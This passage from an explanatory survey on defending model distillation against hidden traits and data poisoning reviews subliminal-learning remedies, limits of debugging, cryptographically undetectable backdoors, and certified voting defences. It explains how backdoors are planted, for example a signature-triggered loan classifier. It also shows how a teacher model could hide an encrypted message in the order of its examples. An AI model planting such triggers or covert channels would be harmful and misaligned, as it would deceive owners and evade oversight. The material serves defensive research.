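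Inoculation can also leave the trait in place under other prompts. After Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against the wider effects of insecure code, the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out harmful answers on other subjects. In their Spanish test, inoculation made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters. Scores on two general knowledge tests were about the same with and without inoculation.

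### What other remedies require

Other remedies change what the student trains on, how far its weights may move, or which model becomes the student.

| Remedy | What the owner needs | Must the owner know the trait? | Cost in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave divergence tokens out of the loss | A way to find where teachers with other preferences would have continued differently | Yes | Whatever those tokens would have taught |
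| Limit movement in the trait's direction | The student's weights and a set of test questions about the trait | Yes | About 0.1 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama, on number lists |
| Keep the student close to its base model early in training | The base model's probabilities | No | 0.8 points on average in mathematics, but 7.3 for Llama |
| Keep only what several suppliers agree on | Identifiable suppliers with different faults | No | None in a classification task, but some loss of a taught habit |
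| Use a student with a different base model | Another suitable model | No | Little in the tests described below |

Egan and colleagues classify masking divergence tokens as a remedy that requires knowing which trait to remove. Different preferences have different divergence tokens, so an owner who masked the tokens that carry a love of owls might leave in the ones that carry flattery.

Liu and colleagues limit movement in the trait's direction with a method they call corridor regularisation. Before training, they use test questions with prepared answers to find which changes in the student's probabilities indicate the trait. During training, a program measures this movement, *d*, every five steps and adds a penalty to the loss if it goes beyond a limit *h* in either direction:

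penalty = λ[max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²].

The student trains as usual within the limits. With a malicious Qwen teacher, training within them cut the student's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy. "Owl" answers fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the untrained model's 1.1%.

The results for Llama were less favourable. Ordinary training transferred a clear preference for only one of five animals, owls, but the penalty reduced the student's accuracy by about four points for nearly all five. An owner who guarded against several traits could therefore lose accuracy to prevent transfers that might never have happened, and a trait missing from the test questions could still transfer.

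### Slowing the first part of training

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, describe a remedy that doesn't require a known trait. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for departing from the base model:

L = L_CE + λ(t) · KL(p_base, p_S).

*L_CE* is the usual cross-entropy loss. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

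The researchers trained five student models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics solutions from teachers with a preference for various animals. Ordinary training raised the probability that a student would name its teacher's preferred animal by an average of 3.3 points, while liminal training, which adds a penalty, raised it by 0.9. The students' mathematics scores improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. In Gemma, where the trait was strongest, liminal training gave only partial protection, with the probability rising by 4.1 points compared with 13.3 under ordinary training.

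Timing makes a large difference. In another test, the teacher wrote its mathematics solutions in French, but the owner wanted the student to still answer English questions in English.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty that fades after the first pass | 5.5% | 51.8% |
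| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The French figures are averages over training. In a separate comparison, stopping training early did not prevent animal preferences from passing to the student, so a shorter run can't replace an early penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why the early penalty is so much better.

They could not reliably get misalignment to pass to their students, so they could not test whether the method prevents it. Liu and colleagues tested penalties for departing from the base model against a malicious teacher. Penalties strong enough to match the corridor's protection lowered task accuracy by about 12 points. But Liu and colleagues varied only the penalty's strength, and one that faded during training might have lowered accuracy less.

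### Keeping what several suppliers agree on

An owner with several suppliers can compare what each one teaches. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train a separate model on each supplier's data, combine the models' predictions token by token, and use the combination to write new answers. A fresh student then trains on those answers. They tried two rules for combining predictions:

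- The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any of the models gives it.
- The base-relative rule looks at how each model differs from the base model. If all of them raise a token's probability, or all lower it, the rule makes the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability.

Both rules then rescale the results so they add up to 100%. In the invented example below, both suppliers teach the model to tell a joke, but only supplier A passes on a liking for pandas.

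| Next token | Base model | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a joke | 10% | 50% | 60% | 55% | 71% | 56% |
| "Panda" | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 14% | 11% |
| Anything else | 80% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 33% |

Averaging keeps half of the added preference for pandas. The two rules remove nearly all of it and keep the joke, which is slightly more likely under the minimum rule.

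Narang and colleagues ran a real version of this test, in which one supplier's data carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other's carried one for eagles. Under the base-relative rule, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke. Its rates of naming the two animals exceeded the base model's by a total of only 0.55 percentage points.

In a more practical test, four data sets taught models to classify users' requests, and one to three of these data sets also contained bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, about as well as the models trained on single data sets, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of their medical answers.

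Requiring every supplier to agree can lose part of the lesson. When one of four suppliers left out the jokes, this minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. Requiring only three of the four to agree raised the count to 104, but this looser rule is easier to corrupt. In the medical test, it gave 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad supplier and 36 out of 80 with three. Narang and colleagues built all the data sets themselves, so the tests don't show how often independent suppliers would have different faults.

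Consensus and STIFLE treat agreement in opposite ways, so an owner who confused them could do real damage. STIFLE compares data from one teacher and treats whatever recurs as suspect, whereas consensus compares data from different suppliers and keeps whatever they share. If a single saboteur sold data under three names, consensus would preserve the trait as part of the lesson. STIFLE might mistake a skill for the trait if it were given data from several honest teachers of that skill.

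### A student with a different base model

Many hidden traits pass best between models that share their starting weights, so an owner could choose a student unrelated to the teacher. Liu and colleagues tested this with number lists from three model families. The table shows the share of malicious answers students gave after training on a malicious teacher's lists.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
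|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Changing the model family almost eliminated the transfer wherever it had occurred, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen the examples that should have most strongly suggested the trait to the new student. The students still learned the lists, predicting at least 96% of the tokens correctly.

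In Prasanna and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, a Llama student named its Qwen teacher's favourite animal 34% of the time. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues used only number lists, while the Llama student also learned from ordinary answers to general instructions. The pro-UK and other biases in the earlier data about brevity passed between model families through the same kind of answers. The mathematics also transferred very well, so an owner may lose little skill by choosing an unrelated student, but can't rely on that choice to keep the teacher's preferences out.

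## When can no test tell help from corruption?

The tests in the last two sections can fail for practical reasons. For example, DUTI misses errors that its trusted items don't cover, and STIFLE can misclassify a skill as a trait if the skill recurs more evenly. Better methods might fix these problems. Other limits apply to every test of a certain kind, but each limit depends on assumptions about what the teacher controls and what the owner knows.

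### Two explanations for the same labels

Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2020), in *Theory of Machine Learning Debugging via M-estimation*, analyse a contest between a bug generator, which corrupts labels, and a debugger, which tries to find them. The student is a linear regression with *p* parameters. The generator can change *t* labels by any amount. The debugger can look up the true labels of *m* items, but *m* must be smaller than *p*, because with enough true labels the debugger could work out the right parameters from those alone. The generator knows which items the debugger will check.

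The debugger works much like DUTI. It looks for parameters β and label errors γ that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β − γᵢ)² + (η/2m) Σ (ỹⱼ − x̃ⱼ·β)² + λ Σ |γᵢ|.

The first term is the misfit to the *n* supplied labels after removing the suspected errors. The second, weighted by η, is the misfit to the checked labels, which are marked with a tilde. The third penalizes the total size of the suspected errors.

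The generator exploits that preference. Suppose a student learns the slope of a line from two items, at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. The true slope is 1, so the correct labels are 1 and 2, but the generator raises the second label to 3. Two explanations fit the labels exactly.

| Explanation | Slope | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| The one the debugger prefers | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

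The debugger flags the correct label as the bad one. No method that uses only these two labels can be right in every case, because the labels would be the same if the true slope were 1.5 and somebody had lowered the first label from 1.5 to 1. The 3 would then be correct, and perhaps even a helpful teacher's repair.

Looking up either true label would settle the question. But Zhang, Zhu and Loh give an example with three such pairs, each with its own parameter. A debugger that can look up only two labels has to leave one pair unchecked, and the generator corrupts that pair.

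In general, the generator can always fool this debugger if, for every choice of *m* checks, there is a set of label changes with three properties:

1. The student could fit all the changes exactly by shifting its parameters.
2. That shift would not alter its predictions for the checked items.
3. Some *t* of the changes add up to at least as much, in absolute size, as all the others together.

The generator makes only those *t* changes. The debugger can then explain the labels by shifting the parameters and attributing the errors to the other items. This false explanation fits every supplied and checked label, and its total error is no larger than that of the true one. In the two-item example, the changes are 0.5 and 1, and the generator makes only the second.

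### Why the debugger often wins anyway

Real data seldom come in such pairs. Zhang, Zhu and Loh tested the debugger on four public data sets and one artificial one. The labels fitted a linear model exactly before the generator changed them, and the generator tried every possible choice of one or two labels to corrupt. The table shows in how many of 50 trials the debugger still found exactly the corrupted labels, without checking any true labels.

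| Data | Parameters | 2 items per parameter, 1 error | 2 items per parameter, 2 errors | 4 items per parameter, 1 error | 4 items per parameter, 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts | 5 | 32 | 0 | 49 | 42 |
| Concrete | 6 | 37 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Red wine | 10 | 20 | 0 | 47 | 24 |
| Songs | 91 | 47 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| Artificial | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

More data helped the debugger because each parameter then affects more items, so a false explanation has to attribute the error to more of them. To keep the computation manageable, the experimenters made the generator use errors of equal size. This hardly matters for a single error, but a generator with two errors could probably do better if it could set their sizes freely.

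The revised paper, *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression* (Zhang, Zhu and Loh, 2021), adds a debugger that chooses its checks by calculating the generator's best reply. On a small data set about concrete, this method worked better than checking the items with the most leverage over the student. Random checks were less effective overall, but they sometimes succeeded because the generator couldn't predict them. Owners therefore have a reason to keep their choice of checks secret.

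### Is it a trigger or an ordinary feature?

The debugger in this contest knows that the true labels follow a linear rule, but the owner of an image classifier has no such rule for which images show a cat. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the correct labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and other researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities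 in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained only on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than giving a formal proof, but there is a simple proof for tests that use only the data. Photographers who happened to take many pictures of cats in hats could produce the same data set as an attacker. A test that always gives the same verdict on that data set must be wrong in one of the two cases.

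The same problem can arise when a student learns to detect malware. A software publisher can attach a digital signature to its files, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose every signed file in the training data is clean, so the student learns to treat files with that signature as clean. This lesson is useful if the publisher is honest, but it is a backdoor if the publisher supplied the files in order to sign malware later, and the data and the student are identical in both cases.

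Defences therefore have to assume something about the attack or the clean data, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each common assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned items look different inside the model | An attacker who knows the defence can make them look similar |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | A hat is neither |
| Poisoned items don't help the student on clean inputs | Correctly labelled poison can help |
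| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If *g*(*k*) is the student's average performance on examples with a feature when *k* of its training examples have that feature, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Their program finds the training examples that carry the strongest feature and removes them. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted trigger first. The program worked well against a range of standard attacks. But their example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, where one extra picture quickly improves accuracy. In a clean data set, the program could remove the examples that the student needs most.

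An owner can avoid the problem by using outside knowledge. For example, an owner who knows that hats are irrelevant to whether an animal is a cat can add hats to test pictures and see whether the student's answers change. This shows whether the student's behaviour is acceptable, but not whether anyone planted it.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

An owner who doesn't know which feature to test could search for any unusual behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient search will find certain backdoors, assuming some problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

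In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly.

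The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether an application's details contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers as before. The bank could submit applications for years without finding one on which the altered and original classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. Even seeing some altered applications wouldn't let the bank make a new one. However, this guarantee holds only if the bank can't look inside the classifier, where it might notice the signature check.

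The second construction stays hidden even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple students that pass their inputs through a layer of random numbers and train only what comes after it. The company uses the bank's data and follows the algorithm, except that it replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

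In both constructions, the attacker trains the student or changes it directly. A teacher that only supplies data has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would leave detectable traces. An owner prevents the second attack by training the student and generating the random numbers independently.

The signature backdoor, like other backdoors whose triggers are missing from the student's data, should not pass through ordinary distillation, because a bank that chooses the inputs itself will almost certainly never include a valid signature. But a bank that adopts the altered classifier and trains it further may keep the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues can build it to survive such training.

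### What a teacher can't hide in labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on how far cryptography can help a teacher that supplies only data. In the paper's setting, the attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, and the rule can reach the student only through the labels of the training examples. Kaneko proves that if the attacker can plant such a rule, an owner can reconstruct it from the same number of labelled examples.

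The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. The training program takes labelled examples and produces a student that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so the program must have learned the rule for which inputs are triggers. An owner with as many examples can run the same program to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the student either.

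Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the owner each trained a model on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table shows how well each model recognised triggers in new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

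| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Owner's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the harder rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

This helps only an owner who has examples of triggered inputs, which a security team can collect after an attack. Kaneko tried to do without such examples by using an existing program, Piccolo, to search a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of words that all had to appear together, the owner could reconstruct rules of up to eight words. With ten words, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

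The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the training inputs to suit the secret rule. It therefore may not apply to a teacher that writes or edits its examples, as many in earlier sections did.

Kaneko contrasts this result with one from 2025 by Christiano and colleagues, who let the attacker choose the student's entire behaviour. The defender then has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the attacker has to choose from an efficiently learnable class of behaviours. They also proved, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence exists when the attacker can choose from general programs of moderate size.

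### A code between teacher and student

A teacher can also hide a message in the order of its training examples if the student already knows how to decode it. Ten different examples can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to carry a message of 21 bits. Every example can be true and useful, and the set can be exactly the one an honest teacher would choose. If the teacher encrypts the message first, the order can look random to anyone without the key.

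Theorists of teaching call this collusion. It worries them because a student that can read the code could learn any rule from a message that describes it, which makes teaching look easier than it is. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every consistent student, which rules out collusion. A weaker safeguard requires the student to still reach the same rule when somebody adds more true examples or changes their order.

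An owner can destroy a message hidden in the order of the training examples by shuffling them, but a teacher could also hide one in which examples it chooses or how it words them. Ordinary students don't contain a decoder for such messages. A saboteur who supplied both the training data and the base model could have built one in, so an owner gains some protection by getting the two from unrelated sources.

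Subliminal learning resembles collusion, except that the teacher and student share starting weights instead of an agreed code. But it isn't perfectly secret, since SALVE could usually recover the teacher's favorite animal from the number lists.

### Limiting damage without finding it

An owner who can't detect corruption may still be able to limit its effects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, by using a known property of the correct answers.

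As a simplified example, suppose the correct answers follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, but a backdoor makes the student answer 100 when *x* = 7. The owner knows that the correct answers lie on a line through zero but doesn't know its slope. To find the answer for 7 without showing the student that number, the owner picks a random number, such as 5, asks about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The student answers 24 and 10, which gives the right answer, 14. For malware, nobody knows a rule that would let an owner replace one file with random ones like this.

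Certified defences need less knowledge of the task. They guarantee that a limited number of changes to the training data can't alter a particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed calculation on each training item to assign it to one of several separate parts. It trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training item changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

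Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a file is malicious. An attacker who changes nine votes reduces the result to 26 to 24. Changing a tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the outcome then depends on the rule for ties. With two classes, the number of changes that the vote is sure to tolerate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − b) / 2, rounded down,

where *b* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. The vote therefore tolerates ten added or removed items in the first case and nine in the second. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only five or four altered items.

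Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each model can learn from all the unlabelled images but uses only its own share of the labels, so changing a label affects one vote. The table shows how many changes the vote could tolerate while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Training data | What the attacker can do | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
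|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Add or remove images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Add or remove images | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Change labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Change labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

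Using more models allows a larger winning margin, but leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the general version loses a lot of accuracy and still tolerates changes to fewer than one image in 5,000. The loss is much smaller when the owner can trust the images and only the labels are in doubt.

Much better guarantees against poisoning may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a student needs at least *n* clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, voting among separately trained models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as it can.

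The guarantee has another gap when the attacker can also alter the inputs the student receives after training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers a backdoor only if its trigger would fail on a student trained without poison. A trigger such as a tennis ball can work even on that student, so limiting changes to the training data doesn't stop the attack.

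Voting protects the owner from a small amount of corruption, but it also blocks a small amount of correction. If the 35 models are wrong about the file, a teacher can't reverse their verdict by adding nine correct examples, for the same reason that a saboteur can't reverse a correct verdict by adding nine false ones.

### When one teacher wrote all the data

The guarantee is relative to a student trained on the same data before the attacker changed it. If a single teacher wrote every example, no clean version differs from the training data in only a few examples. All 50 models learn from that teacher, so a trait that runs through its outputs can move every vote in the same direction.

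The certificate could then look excellent. If the models unanimously gave the teacher's preferred answer, the formula would correctly show that the vote could tolerate at least 24 added or removed items, but this tolerance would mean that the teacher's corruption was hard to undo.

An owner with several suppliers can get a more useful guarantee by training a separate model on each supplier's data. If five models agree on an answer, no two suppliers could have changed the result by corrupting their data, because the other three models would still outvote theirs. As with the consensus method, this requires the suppliers to be independent. If five companies had all generated their training text with the same language model, the owner would be counting one teacher's answer five times.
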